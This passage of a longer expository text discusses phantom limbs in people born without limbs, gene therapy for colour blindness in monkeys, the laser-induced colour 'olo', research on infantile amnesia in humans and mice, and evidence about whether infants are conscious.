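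The cages could not have removed all discomfort, either, because the dogs still got hungry, itched and bumped into walls. If they felt no pain at the match, lack of exposure to pain would not obviously be the reason, and if they did feel it, they had already learned something beforehand.

### A limb that was never there

A woman known as A.Z., whom Peter Brugger and colleagues studied in 2000, was born without forearms or legs but had vivid sensations of all four missing limbs. Memory of a limb could explain why people who lose an arm often go on feeling it, but it cannot explain A.Z.'s sensations of limbs, because she never had them. When she moved her phantom hands in a brain scanner, areas that plan movement became active, but the primary sensorimotor areas, which normally control the hands and process sensation from them, did not. Magnetic pulses over the sensorimotor cortex made her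 feel something in the phantom fingers and hand on the opposite side.

Longo, Long and Haggard (2012) conclude in *Mapping the Invisible Hand* that a phantom limb doesn't require memory of an earlier state of the body. A.Z. has never received a signal from a hand, yet she feels hands. Anyone who thinks that each kind of feeling requires earlier exposure to it has to show why her case isn't a counterexample.

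She had, however, seen other people's hands every day of her life. Longo and colleagues describe two explanations for such phantoms. The brain may have an innate layout for a body with four limbs, or people may learn what their own body should be like by seeing the bodies around them.

*Changes in Sensorimotor Cortical Activation in Children Using Prostheses and Prosthetic Simulators* cites postal surveys in which 8% to 18% of people born without a limb had phantoms. If an innate layout or looking at other people were enough to produce a phantom, most of them should have one, so neither explanation fits easily. *Motor Cortex Representation of the Upper-Limb in Individuals Born without a Hand* reports that magnetic pulses to the motor cortex produced no phantom movements in people who were born without a hand and had no phantom. Their brains either had no representation of the missing hand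 or suppressed it so strongly that the pulses could not reach it.

Dreams suggest that a person's own history matters. In *Body representation in dreams of congenital and early-life amputees*, people born without a limb were the least likely to report dreaming of an intact body. Among those who lost a limb after birth, people who were older at the amputation dreamed of an intact body more often.

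The phantoms that do occur seem to shape perception. When pictures of an arm in two positions alternate quickly, people see one arm moving between them, usually along a path that a real arm could follow. *An Overview of the Body Schema and Body Image* describes two people born without arms who watched such pictures. Only the one with phantoms saw the movement as people with arms do.

A.Z. clearly has an experience that she can describe, but it may differ from what amputees feel. A pulse to an amputee's motor cortex produces an immediate twitch in the phantom, like the twitch in the remaining hand, but A.Z. never reported twitches. Since she has never had a hand, she also cannot compare the phantom with a real one.

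### A third cone in an adult eye

Male squirrel monkeys are red-green colour blind. They have cones for short and middle wavelengths but lack the gene for the long-wavelength pigment, so they cannot tell a certain blue-green or a certain red-violet from grey. Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues (2009), in *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates*, gave two adult monkeys the missing pigment.

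Mancuso and colleagues first spent more than a year testing the monkeys' colour vision. A monkey saw a patch of coloured dots among grey dots that varied in size and brightness, and got juice for touching the patch. Each monkey worked through 16 hues three times, and neither learned to find the blue-green or red-violet patches, however vivid they were. They then injected a virus carrying the human gene under the retina. They estimate that between 15% and 36% of the middle-wavelength cones started making the new pigment as well as their own.

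About 20 weeks later, the monkeys began to find the patches. They needed more vivid colours than a female with normal colour vision, with a threshold of about 0.08 on a standard scale compared with less than 0.03 for her, but the improvement lasted for more than two years. The new pigment might only have made the eyes more sensitive to red, so that the monkeys would still confuse a hue with grey, but a different one. To check this, Mancuso and colleagues tested them on other blue-greens that an animal with only two cone types might confuse with grey. The monkeys could tell all of them from grey, and could also tell blue-green from red-violet.

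Practice is unlikely to explain the improvement, because more than a year of it before treatment had achieved nothing. Three other monkeys received an earlier version of the virus that did not change their cones, and the one whose colour vision the team tested had not improved a year later. The improvement came at about the time the gene becomes strongly active in this species, and Mancuso and colleagues conclude that the brain did not have to rewire itself first. They contrast this with the classic finding that an animal deprived of sight in one eye while young permanently loses the use of that eye.

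So an adult brain can use a kind of colour difference it had never received before, apparently without a long period of learning. But Mancuso and colleagues say that they "cannot know whether the animals experience new internal sensations of red and green", and suggest that the new signals may have travelled through circuits that already handled blue and yellow. In that case, a patch that used to look grey might now have looked like an unfamiliar mixture or pattern of familiar colours. The monkeys also trained every day while the gene was becoming active, so they may have been exposed to the new signal before their first successful choice.

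People treated for red-green colour blindness could describe what they saw, but according to *Dyschromatopsia*, a 2024 review, there was still no effective treatment. Researchers have treated children with achromatopsia, whose cones don't work and who see no colour. In *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia*, two of four children treated between the ages of 10 and 15 afterwards had cone signals in the visual cortex, arranged in the same map of the visual field as in people with normal sight. Their brains could apparently process cone signals after at least a decade without them. A signal in the cortex is not itself an experience of colour, though, and Lau and colleagues would say that it produces one only if something else in the brain registers it.

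### Olo

*Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* (Fong, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Berkeley and the University of Washington with people who could report what they saw. The researchers used a laser to try to excite only the middle-wavelength (M) cones. Natural light never does this, because the long-wavelength (L) and short-wavelength (S) cones together respond to all the wavelengths that M cones do. The researchers named the resulting colour "olo".

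The researchers first mapped 1,000 to 2,000 cones in each of five people's retinas and identified each cone's type. Each person then stared at a fixed point while a laser scanned a small square to one side, about as wide as a little fingernail at arm's length. Infrared imaging tracked the eye's movements, and the laser delivered 100,000 tiny doses of light a second to the chosen cones.

Fong and colleagues estimate that only a third of the light that cones caught stayed in the target cone, and the rest went to its neighbours. In one subject's eye, 32 of every 100 cones were M cones. If each M cone is given one unit of light, it keeps a third of a unit, and the other two-thirds from all 32 doses spreads over the whole patch, adding about 0.21 units to every cone. An M cone then catches about 0.55 units and an L cone about 0.21. Ignoring differences in how sensitive the cones are to the laser's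 wavelength, the M cones got about two and a half times as much light as the others. This was still outside the natural range, though it was not the pure M-cone signal.

Fong and colleagues used colour matching to show that olo lies beyond the most saturated colours of ordinary vision. Subjects saw olo and an adjustable colour in turn, in the same place, and turned dials until the two looked the same. All of them had to add white to olo before it matched even the purest teal light, at wavelengths between 501 and 512 nanometres. They called olo "teal", "green", "blue-greenish" and "green, a little blue", and rated its saturation 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for the pure lights that matched it in hue.

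Three of the five subjects were co-authors who knew the purpose of the study, and all five worked in the laboratories involved. But they did not know which condition they were seeing, and in some trials the researchers deliberately aimed the laser two cones away from its target. The colour then shifted back towards the laser's natural colour. The subjects could also see a red line on an olo background, made with a single green laser, and say which way it pointed. When the laser was off target, they could only guess.

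### Does a new colour refute the learning claim?

No one had seen olo before, yet people recognised it as a colour, compared it with others and named it. This refutes the simplest version of the learning claim, that experiencing a quality requires earlier exposure to that same quality. In the eighteenth century, David Hume allowed a milder exception to his view that simple ideas are copies of earlier sensations. He thought someone who had seen every shade of blue except one could still imagine the missing shade. Olo is a similar case, although it lies past the end of the series instead of in a gap in the middle.

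Lau and colleagues can accept olo because their account requires a learned map, not prior experience of every point on it. The sensory coding they describe is smooth, so an unusually strong M signal would excite some of the same neurons as teal, but share even fewer with grey than ordinary teal does. Years of seeing ordinary greens and blues would already have shaped the wiring behind these comparisons. This fits the subjects' description of olo as a familiar hue, more saturated than any they had seen. Similarly, someone who has only lifted weights of up to 20 kilograms can feel that 25 is heavier.

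But if the map can supply a quality for a signal that has never occurred, the quality consists of comparisons the brain is able to make rather than ones it remembers, since nobody had compared olo with anything. Rosenthal's account, which needs no memory, describes olo just as well.

Olo extends a scale that its viewers already had. The monkeys are a better test in one respect, because the new pigment gave them a new dimension of difference, in which things can vary without becoming bluer, yellower, lighter or darker. If a new kind of experience came with it as soon as the signal arrived, it would be much harder to say that the experience depended on learned colour relations. But monkeys, unlike people, cannot tell us what they experienced.

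Fong and colleagues propose an experiment that would combine the strengths of both. Their laser could treat some of a red-green colour-blind person's cones as if they contained the missing pigment, and the person could describe what he saw. If he reported on the first trial a colour that was neither bluish, yellowish nor grey, that would count strongly against the view that colours have to be learned. If he noticed nothing new for weeks and then gradually began to see red, Lau and colleagues would have the evidence they lack. He might also see a difference at once but be unable to say what kind of difference it was, as Project Prakash patients could see a shape without knowing how it would feel. Because he would already have decades of visual experience, the result could not show whether a brain that had learned nothing would see anything.

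## Why do people forget their first years?

Every adult once had a brain that had learned almost nothing, but nobody can describe that time because nobody remembers it. Most people's earliest memories are from the age of three or four, although by then they have learned to walk, talk and recognise their families.

The American psychologist Caroline Miles was one of the first to measure this gap. In the 1890s she asked people for their earliest memory and their age at the time, and the ages averaged about three years. Sigmund Freud named infantile amnesia and attributed it to repression, the mind keeping disturbing memories out of consciousness. Repression might explain why people forget frightening events from those years, but not why they also forget ordinary ones. Young mice and rats forget too, presumably for reasons other than repression.

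### How old is the earliest memory?

Researchers still use Miles's method of asking adults to describe their earliest memory and say how old they were. Klusmann and Wessel (2019), in *Manipulating the reported age in earliest memories in a Dutch community sample*, put the average age for Western countries at three and a half. But memories carry no dates, so people estimate their age from how clear the memory seems or from landmarks such as moving house or starting school.

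These estimates are easy to shift. Klusmann and Wessel showed 619 Dutch adults examples of earliest memories before asking for their own. One group's examples came from ages one and two, another's from ages five and six, and a control group's gave no ages. People who had read the earliest examples dated their own memories significantly earlier than the control group did, while the later examples made almost no difference. Stronger pressure had a larger effect in an experiment by Malinoski and Lynn, where the average age of people's earliest reported memory was 3.7 at first and 1.6 after repeated suggestion and visualisation exercises.

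Some first memories are probably false. For *Fictional First Memories*, Akhtar, Justice and colleagues (2018) collected first memories from 6,641 people, who dated them to an average age of 3.2. About 40% claimed a memory from age two or younger, and according to The Journal, an Irish news site, 893 claimed one from age one or younger. The researchers had told people to report only memories they were certain of, and nothing they knew from a photograph or family story (City St George's, 2018, *Forty per cent of people have a fictional first memory says study*). Akhtar and colleagues concluded that people had unknowingly constructed these very early memories.

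This conclusion relies partly on the assumption that nobody can form a lasting memory so young. Some of the memories could be real but wrongly dated, such as a memory from the age of three that someone places at one and a half. People also date memories too late. *The Fate of Childhood Memories* reports that as children grew older, they gave later ages for the same early memories, so some memories that adults place at four may come from an earlier age. Errors in both directions make the boundary at three and a half imprecise, though few researchers doubt that memories from before it are scarce.

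### How long do infants remember things?

Infants do remember, but not for long. The psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier devised an experiment in which a mobile hangs over a baby's cot while the experimenter counts the baby's kicks. The experimenter then ties a ribbon from the mobile to the baby's ankle, so that kicking moves the mobile, and the baby kicks more. Days later, the experimenter hangs the mobile again without the ribbon. If the baby kicks more than she did at the start, she has remembered something.

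Rovee-Collier found that two-month-olds remembered what they had learned for a day or two, three-month-olds for about a week and six-month-olds for about two weeks. Older infants learned to press a lever that made a toy train run. One-year-olds remembered this for about eight weeks, and 18-month-olds for about thirteen.

Behm, Turk-Browne and Kibbe (2025) point out in *The ubiquity of episodic-like memory during infancy* that up to three days after training, infants of three and six months kicked more for the original mobile than for a new one. Changing parts of the mobile, or even the baby's surroundings, removed the extra kicking. The babies had apparently linked what they learned to a particular object and place, so the kicking may be more than a conditioned habit.

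Deferred imitation avoids the worry about habit. An adult does something unusual with a toy while the baby only watches, and the baby gets the toy after a delay. She has never practised the action, so if she copies it she must have remembered seeing it. Six-month-olds can do this a day later, and Andrew Meltzoff found that infants of 14 and 16 months could do it after up to four months.

Behm and colleagues call a memory "episodic-like" if an infant forms it after one or a few brief encounters and it links things that have no natural connection, such as a face and a place. They avoid "episodic" because a baby can't say whether she remembers an event as something that happened to her.

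By this standard, not every looking experiment tests the right thing. Babies as young as three days can recognise a picture they have had plenty of time to study, and in some studies infants still recognised one two weeks later, but that could be mere familiarity. When infants see a picture for a minute or less and are tested two or three minutes later, they don't show a preference for a new picture until they are between six and nine months old. Recognition after such a brief viewing probably depends on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that adults need to store and retrieve memories of events. People with developmental amnesia, who usually suffered damage to the hippocampus in their first year, show no preference for a new picture after a brief viewing and a two-minute wait.

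Ordinary forgetting over a long time does not explain infantile amnesia well, so something else must be different about the first years. *The Fate of Childhood Memories* describes studies in which children lost their early memories at a constant rate. Suppose a girl stores 100 events a year and loses half of her remaining memories every two years. At the age of eight, she still has 71 events from a year ago, 25 from when she was four, 18 from when she was three, and 12 or 13 from when she was two. She has about 71% as many memories from each year as from the year after it, so they thin out evenly, with no sharp drop at three or four. *Developmental Changes in Memory-Related Linguistic Skills and Their Relationship to Episodic Recall* likewise concludes that faster forgetting in childhood does not explain the boundary of infantile amnesia well.

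### Where might the memories be lost?

| Explanation | What goes wrong | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| No encoding | The infant brain never records the event | Nothing can bring the memory back |
| Poor storage | The brain records the event, but the record breaks down | Recovery gets harder with time |
| Failed retrieval | The record survives, but ordinary reminders don't reach it | A strong enough cue can bring the memory back |
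| Missing cognitive equipment | The child lacks an ability needed to keep or organise memories of her own life | Lasting memories begin when the ability develops |

The explanations can be combined. A child might record events poorly and then lose access to most of what she recorded.

Psychologists have proposed several abilities that lasting memories may require and young children may lack. One is language. A toddler who has no words for an event may later be unable to recall it by talking or thinking in words. But having the words at the time is evidently not enough, since many two-year-olds can talk, and *Developmental Changes in Memory-Related Linguistic Skills* notes that children of two and three have relatively good memories, most of which they will lose.

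Mark Howe and Mary Courage proposed in 1993 that people forget their first years because they did not yet have a concept of self. Children begin to recognise themselves in a mirror towards the end of their second year. Before that, on this view, a child can remember a dog and a garden but has no "me" to organise memories of what happened there. This fits the scarcity of memories from before age two, but if most people's memories begin at three and a half, it leaves more than a year unexplained.

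In 1995, Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman argued for a stricter requirement, that a child can remember an event as something she experienced only if she understands that she knows about it *because* she experienced it. A three-year-old who has looked inside a box may know that there is a pencil in it without being able to say that she knows because she looked. In Tulving's terms, she has noetic consciousness of the fact but not yet autonoetic consciousness of having found it out. Children usually gain this understanding at around four, which fits the boundary better.

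The main objection to all three proposals is that mice also forget what they learned in infancy, though they have no language and no theory of how they came to know things. Guskjolen, Kenney and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Recovery of "Lost" Infant Memories in Mice* that a complete explanation cannot rely on purely human abilities. Those abilities may still contribute in humans. Mice begin to forget more slowly in about their fourth week, and whatever causes that change could be one of several things that end infant amnesia in humans.

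### Do infants record events at all?

Researchers used to think that the hippocampus played little part in memory until the age of four or five. Testing this requires measuring activity deep in the brain while a baby is awake and looking at something, but babies in a scanner wriggle, cry and fall asleep. The Transmitter's *What infant fMRI is revealing about the developing mind* describes the neuroscientist Nick Turk-Browne playing peek-a-boo beside the scanner and reaching in to return a dummy. His team gets about one usable experiment from each session.

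In *Hippocampal encoding of memories in human infants*, Yates and colleagues (2025) scanned 26 infants aged 4 to 25 months. Each infant saw a new photograph of a face, an object or a scene for two seconds, against a moving pattern that held her attention. About a minute later, after several other pictures, she saw the same photograph beside a new one of the same kind.

The scans from the first viewing showed more activity in the hippocampus when infants saw pictures that they later looked at for longer than the new ones. The difference was strongest towards the back of the hippocampus, the part most closely associated with memory for events in adults. It was reliable only in infants older than twelve months, about half the group. Activity in the visual cortex was equally strong in the younger infants, so poorer scans do not seem to explain the age difference.

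Here, unlike in the cat-and-dog experiments, the researchers treated longer looking at the *old* picture as the sign of memory, because infants who have seen something only briefly tend to look at it again. This interpretation is reasonable, and infants with a stronger preference for old pictures also showed a larger difference in the hippocampus. But Yates acknowledges in *Episodic-like memory in infancy*, published by the International Congress of Infant Studies, that researchers usually associate this preference with partial learning. The task also tested memory for single pictures, not for the links between a person, a place and a time that make up a remembered event.

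The experiment is good evidence that a one-year-old's hippocampus can record experiences. It is weaker evidence about storage, because the infants had to remember each picture for only about a minute. If a child can record individual events at one but her adult memories begin at three and a half, then more than two years of recorded events are later lost or cannot be recalled. Turk-Browne thinks the most likely reason is a mismatch between how an infant stored an event and the cues an adult uses to search for it. In Scientific American's *We Make Memories as Babies—So Why Do We Forget Them?*, Yates points out that "even just going from crawling to walking" changes how a child sees the world.

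### New neurons and forgetting

Researchers can interfere with a memory after a mouse has formed it. In the usual experiment, a mouse explores an unfamiliar box and gets a few mild shocks through the floor. If it freezes when it is put back in the box, it has remembered that the place is dangerous.

In *Hippocampal Neurogenesis Regulates Forgetting During Adulthood and Infancy*, Akers and colleagues (2014) used shocks to train mice aged 17 days and 60 days, roughly infants and young adults. Both groups reacted equally to the shocks and froze the next day. The adults still froze four weeks later, but the infants already froze much less after one week.

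Akers and colleagues suspected that people forget their first years because of neurogenesis, the growth of new neurons. The hippocampus keeps adding neurons after birth, much faster in infants than in adults. Their connections may compete with or replace existing ones, so a network that takes in new information easily may have trouble retaining what it already stores.

To test this, they gave adult mice a running wheel after training, because running increases neurogenesis. Six weeks later, these mice froze less than mice that had not run. A locked wheel didn't have this effect, and neither did running before training, so running had not simply made the mice less anxious. Running has many other effects on the body, so the researchers also used mice in which a drug kills dividing cells. When the drug stopped running from adding new neurons, running no longer caused forgetting.

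They then reduced neurogenesis in infant mice. These mice remembered as well as normal infants after a day and better after a week.

The researchers also tested guinea pigs and degus, two South American rodents. A guinea pig spends about 65 days in the womb, compared with a mouse's 21, and is born with most of these neurons already in place. Infant degus remembered the shock box for a month, and infant guinea pigs remembered a location in a water maze for just as long. When the researchers increased neurogenesis with a drug, both species forgot.

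This is strong evidence that neurogenesis causes forgetting, at least in rodents. *Memory processing by hippocampal adult-born neurons*, a later review, describes similar results in rats across several tasks. It also reports that mice with few new neurons had more trouble telling similar memories apart, so some forgetting may be useful. But these experiments cannot show whether the new connections destroy old memories or only make them hard to retrieve.

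Besides neurogenesis, this forgetting involves microglia, immune cells in the brain that also help prune connections between neurons during development. In *Microglial activity during postnatal development is required for infantile amnesia in mice* (2026), Stewart, Zielke and colleagues gave infant mice minocycline, an antibiotic that suppresses microglia, from day 16 to day 25, and trained them with a shock in a box on day 17. Treated and untreated mice froze equally on day 18, but on day 25 the treated mice froze significantly more. They did not freeze more in a different box, and treated mice that had never had a shock did not freeze, so the drug had not just made them fearful.

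Minocycline has broad effects, and it also reduced the mesh-like structures that surround some neurons and help stabilise their connections. The result is more convincing because a second drug, which blocks a receptor that microglia use to receive signals from neurons, had the same effect on memory. Stewart and colleagues also found that minocycline increased the number of engram cells in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, and how often these cells became active again at the test. Microglia might clear away connections that new neurons have made redundant, which would make the two mechanisms parts of one process, but neither experiment tested this.

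### Bringing a lost memory back

Guskjolen and colleagues, from the same Toronto laboratory as Akers, asked whether the infant memories still existed. They used mice genetically modified so that an injection makes whichever neurons are active at the time permanently sensitive to blue light. They injected the mice around the time of training, at 17 days old, to make the neurons that were active while the mice learned about the box sensitive to the light.

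The researchers put the mice back in the box 15, 30 or 90 days later. The mice barely froze unless the researchers shone blue light on the labelled cells in the dentate gyrus, the part of the hippocampus where new neurons grow. When the light went off, they stopped freezing.

The light could have caused freezing for reasons unrelated to the memory, so the researchers ran three controls. Light had no effect on mice whose neurons were unlabelled, or on mice whose labelled neurons had been active in the home cage or in a different, harmless box. It caused freezing only when the labelled neurons had been active during the frightening experience. Stimulating these neurons also reactivated labelled cells in other parts of the hippocampus and, after longer delays, in parts of the cortex, as if activating part of the old pattern had helped to restore the rest.

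Recovery was only partial. The stimulated mice froze 14–24% of the time, whereas mice trained as adults froze 61–72% of the time without stimulation. The light makes all the labelled cells fire together, unlike in natural activity, so it may be a poor cue. Some of the connections may also be gone. Guskjolen and colleagues conclude that infant forgetting probably involves both failed storage and failed retrieval.

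Earlier attempts to recover infant memories without light had worked over shorter periods. In one study, a drug given before the test brought back a fear that rats had learned in infancy ten days after training, but not sixty days after. *Memory engram stability and flexibility* (Zaki and Cai, 2024) describes more recent work in which researchers artificially reactivated an infant memory in adult mice, and the mice could afterwards recall it naturally.

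### A month later, but not a week later

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Retrosplenial cortex maturation aligns with the transition from infant forgetting to persistent memory*, found a case where a memory was harder to recover soon after learning than later. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the memory had simply decayed.

They trained mice at 17, 25 and 60 days old and tested them a day or a week later. Mice of all three ages froze after a day, but after a week the 17-day-olds froze much less than the others. The researchers also mapped which neurons across the brain were active during the one-day test. In the two older groups, but not in the infants, remembering the shock involved more activity in several areas of the cortex, including the retrosplenial cortex. This region towards the back of the brain helps adults keep memories for the long term.

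Next, the researchers labelled the retrosplenial neurons that were active during the one-day test and used a drug to stimulate them every day for the following week. This strengthened memory considerably in adults and slightly in 25-day-olds, but had no effect in infants.

In the last experiment, the researchers labelled the retrosplenial neurons that were active while 17-day-old mice were learning. The drug had no effect on mice that received it a week later, but those that received it 33 days after training, as young adults, froze much more than untreated mice.

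The stimulated mice froze more in the original box than in one with a different floor, decoration and smell. Stimulating cells labelled in two other brain regions had no effect after 33 days. So the retrosplenial cells seem to have held information specific to what the mice had learned, and for the first week the rest of the brain apparently could not use it.

During the same month, the cells lost many of their dendritic spines, the tiny bumps where neurons receive signals. Jin and colleagues suggest that this loss may be part of what makes the old cells useful, but they show only that the two changes happen together. They could not tell which connections disappeared. The drug also makes cells more excitable for hours, so using it can't show how a memory normally unfolds.

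It is also unclear how important these cells are in ordinary remembering. Stimulating them can bring a memory back, but when the researchers silenced the equivalent cells in adult mice, the mice remembered the box just as well a week after training.

Together with the light experiments, this makes failed retrieval the best-supported explanation for *some* of the forgetting in young mice. Light on the hippocampus worked 15 days after training, while the drug in the retrosplenial cortex failed at 7 days and worked at 33. The two methods differ too much to establish exactly when a mouse's brain becomes able to use its infant memories.

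### What a frightened mouse can't tell us

Freezing shows that a mouse has kept a link between a place and a shock, but not that it remembers the event itself. A person can likewise be afraid of dogs without remembering a particular afternoon when one jumped up at her. If researchers could stimulate the right cells in a person's brain, they might make her uneasy in her old nursery without bringing back a scene. She could tell them whether she remembered a scene or only felt uneasy, but a mouse can't.

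The controls narrow this gap a little. The mice froze in response to the activation of cells from one experience but not from others, and they froze more in the right place, so the cells stored more than a general tendency to be afraid. But that information could be implicit memory, which is why Behm and colleagues use the term "episodic-like" for animals as well as infants.

Time is another problem. Ninety days is a long time for a mouse, but a 40-year-old trying to remember being a one-year-old would have to recover a memory after decades of growth and new learning. A mouse's memory of a few shocks in a box is also much simpler than a child's memory of a birthday party, which involves people, speech and a sequence of events.

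Unlike guinea pigs, mice forget their early memories, because the two species are born at different stages of brain development. Human babies forget as mice do, and according to Turk-Browne the human hippocampus doubles in size during the first two years. But nobody can ethically increase or suppress neurogenesis in a baby to see what happens to her memory, or label her neurons and stimulate them when she grows up. The survival of infant memories in people therefore remains a reasonable guess from animal evidence.

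### What lasts when the memory is gone

Infants seem to learn general patterns before they can store particular events. A 2021 study by Turk-Browne's group found activity in the hippocampus of babies as young as three months while they picked up regularities in what they saw, a process called statistical learning. Columbia News' *Why Don't We Remember Being a Baby?* (2025) illustrates the difference with restaurants. Remembering last night's Thai meal with visitors requires memory for an event, but knowing what restaurants usually look like, and that someone will seat you before you order, requires only general knowledge.

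Animal studies suggest that learning patterns and remembering particular events use different pathways through the hippocampus, and that the pathway for patterns matures first. Yates speculates that this order is useful because a baby who doesn't yet know what is normal has little basis for judging which events are worth storing. If so, infants forget many of the particular events they learn from but keep much of what they learned.

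Forgotten events can also change how an animal learns afterwards. Jin and colleagues cite research in which early learning helped the brain's memory system mature and changed how it stored later memories. They also cite work showing that forgotten infant memories leave a molecular trace in the amygdala. An animal that no longer fears a place may therefore still differ from one that never learned to fear it.

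Remembering too early may be harmful. In rodents, hardship in early life ends infantile amnesia sooner, and activating a mother's immune system during pregnancy can prevent it in her male offspring. In people, early hardship and maternal immune activation are risk factors for psychiatric or developmental disorders. Jin and colleagues suggest that forgetting may protect the young brain, though an early end to forgetting might instead be a side effect of whatever causes the disorders.

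The years people forget have lasting effects, which are easiest to see in perception. Most English speakers lost the ability to tell the two Hindi "t" sounds apart during their first year, which none of them can remember.

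## Does forgetting infancy show that infants felt nothing?

Nobody remembers cutting a first tooth, though most babies look miserable doing it. Some people conclude from this lack of memory that the babies felt nothing, and that adults remember nothing of infancy because infants have no experiences to remember.

To conclude that infants felt nothing because no adult remembers infancy, we need a premise that links experience to later memory. Only the recall claim provides one, since later forgetting is irrelevant to the short-span and learning claims.

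Even the recall claim, in its usual form, is too weak to show that infants felt nothing. It requires only that a person could store the moment and later remember it, and babies do store things. Six-month-olds copy an action they watched the day before, and Yates and colleagues found that the hippocampus records pictures at around the age of one. The claim would have to require that the person can still remember the moment as an adult.

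The claim that people felt only what they remember as adults has strange results. Suppose a llama spits at two-year-old twins at a zoo. Both scream and talk about it for a week, but at thirty only one remembers it. On the strict version of the claim, only that twin was ever upset, and whether she was upset at two depended on what happened in her brain over the next 28 years. Since most people's earliest memories date from age three or four, the claim also implies that a two-year-old who says "my knee hurts" is usually not in pain.

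Adults forget most of their lives too. Few people can say what they had for lunch on a particular Tuesday two months ago, and nobody infers that they didn't taste it. A missing memory is evidence against an experience only if the experience would probably have left a memory that lasted. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that infants feel things and that they don't. If they feel nothing, adults are certain to remember nothing. If they do feel things, the chance that adults would still remember nothing might be 95%, given how quickly young brains lose what they store. The chance that infants feel things is then

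(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 49%

So forgetting infancy lowers the probability that infants had experiences by one percentage point. The 95% figure is invented, but the result will be similar whenever people would be nearly as likely to forget infancy if they had experiences then as if they had none. Research on infantile amnesia suggests that they would be.

Forgetting infancy does deprive us of a source of evidence. Passos-Ferreira (2023), in *Are Infants Conscious?*, points out that everyone has been a baby, so we should be better placed to know what that is like than what it is like to be a bat or a machine. But because we cannot remember it, we have to study babies from the outside, as we study other animals.

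Infantile amnesia may also be evidence about the kind of experience infants have. In *Typical and disrupted brain circuitry for conscious awareness* (2022), Hu, Cusack and Naci use Antonio Damasio's distinction between core awareness, a basic experience of the present moment, and extended awareness, which reaches beyond the present by drawing on memories of one's own life. A baby who keeps no lasting memories of events would lack extended awareness but could still have core awareness.

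### The case for a late start

A better argument is that infants feel nothing and later remember nothing for the same reason. Perner and Ruffman attributed the forgetting to young children's failure to understand how they come to know about an event. If experience also required some similar understanding, infants who lacked it would feel nothing.

In 2003 Perner and Zoltán Dienes tentatively concluded that children become consciously aware at between 12 and 15 months, give or take three months. They considered when children first show abilities that seem to require consciousness in adults, namely talking, deliberately controlling their actions, and explicit memory, and when they can first have the simplest kind of thought about their own mental states. This approach is more careful than reasoning from what adults remember, because it considers what a child can remember at the time. But dogs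 cannot talk, and few people think that dogs feel nothing. Frohlich and Bayne (2024), in *Markers of consciousness in infants*, argue that if a sign is often missing in people who are conscious, its absence in a baby tells us very little.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers reached a similar conclusion from a higher-order theory of consciousness. On such theories, a person consciously feels a pain only if she is aware of being in pain. If that awareness is a thought, she needs some concept of a mental state to have it. Newborns seem to have no such concepts, so their pains would not be conscious. Carruthers accepts this result. He says it seems wrong because, when we see a baby scream, we imagine being in her place. The pain we imagine is felt, so we assume that hers is too.

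This explanation shows how people might come to believe that babies feel pain even if they didn't. But we imagine ourselves in the place of injured adults in the same way, and we are usually right about them. So the answer depends on whether the higher-order theory is true, and on how much thought it requires for a creature to feel pain.

Other higher-order theorists think consciousness requires less. Passos-Ferreira describes Rocco Gennaro's view that infants have simple concepts of self, time and body from the start, which would let them have simple thoughts about their own states. Uriah Kriegel thinks that a conscious state represents itself, and that it could do so without any concepts. Passos-Ferreira herself doubts that experience requires higher-order thought, because much experience seems purely sensory.

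Some evidence suggests that children monitor their own perception before they can talk. In *Behavioral and Neural Indices of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Preverbal Infants*, experimenters flashed a face on the left or right of a screen for 50 to 300 milliseconds, then hid it behind a pattern. The infant looked to one side, and they timed how long she waited there for the face to return. When the face had been visible for long enough, infants who waited longer were more likely to have looked to the correct side. Waiting is a kind of bet, and these bets tracked individual right and wrong answers, which Cleeremans's U-shaped curve could not show of his betting network. However, the infants were at least a year old, so the result fits Perner and Dienes's date as well as an earlier one.

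### A face at the edge of visibility

When a face flashes on a screen between two patterns, adults report seeing it only if the flash is long enough. When they do, a large electrical wave called the P300 spreads across the brain about 300 milliseconds after the face appears. When they report nothing, the wave is missing. Stanislas Dehaene treats the wave as a signature of conscious perception, because on his theory a sight becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems at once.

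Kouider and colleagues (2013), in *A neural marker of perceptual consciousness in infants*, looked for this wave in 80 infants aged 5, 12 and 15 months, who saw faces flashed for different lengths of time. All three age groups showed a late, slow wave that changed abruptly at about the duration where infants should begin to see the face. A response that only tracked the amount of light would have grown steadily as the flashes lengthened. The wave began later than in adults, at around 750 milliseconds in the older infants and around 900 in the five-month-olds, whose wave was also weaker.

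So by five months a baby's brain has something like the adult threshold between seeing and not seeing. This doesn't establish that she experiences the face, and Bower reported scepticism about that at the time in *Disputed signs of consciousness seen in babies' brains*. Christof Koch and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that a similar wave can occur in comatose patients and be missing in conscious adults. The experiment also didn't include newborns, though Kouider speculated that the wave might be present at two months.

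According to Gabrielsen's news report on the experiment, Kouider thinks the wave shows that the baby is briefly storing the image in working memory, and that consciousness is made up of working memory. If he is right, experience needs memory, but only the kind that lasts for seconds. A five-month-old could briefly hold each face she saw in working memory and remember none of them a year later.

### Signs from several directions

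*Consciousness in the cradle* (Bayne, Frohlich and colleagues, 2023) proposes looking for several signs of consciousness together, because no single sign is reliable. Researchers first find signs that go with consciousness in adults, who can report what they experience, and then ask at what age babies begin to show several of them. The method does not depend on any one theory of consciousness.

One sign that newborns may be conscious comes from the brain at rest. In adults, activity alternates between a network used in daydreaming and networks used in attending to the outside world. Anaesthesia and severe brain injury disrupt this alternation. Hu, Cusack and Naci found an immature form of it in nearly 300 full-term newborns.

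Another sign is the brain's response to a break in a pattern of sounds. Suppose a listener repeatedly hears four identical beeps followed by a different one, *aaaab*. If the next group is *aaaaa*, its beeps are all the same, but it breaks the pattern the listener expects. Adults who are awake and paying attention show a late brain wave in response to such a break, but adults who are asleep, inattentive or in a coma do not. Detecting the break requires remembering the earlier groups. Researchers have found a similar response in newborns.

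The "attentional blink" is a brief failure to notice the second of two pictures shown in quick succession, because the first still occupies attention. In adults, it seems to happen only when they consciously see the first picture. In one experiment, the blink lasted 200 milliseconds in adults and three-year-olds and 1,200 milliseconds in five-month-olds.

The last sign is the McGurk effect, in which someone who is played the sound "ba" while watching lips say "ga" tends to hear "da". The effect disappears when flashing images keep the person from being aware of the lips.

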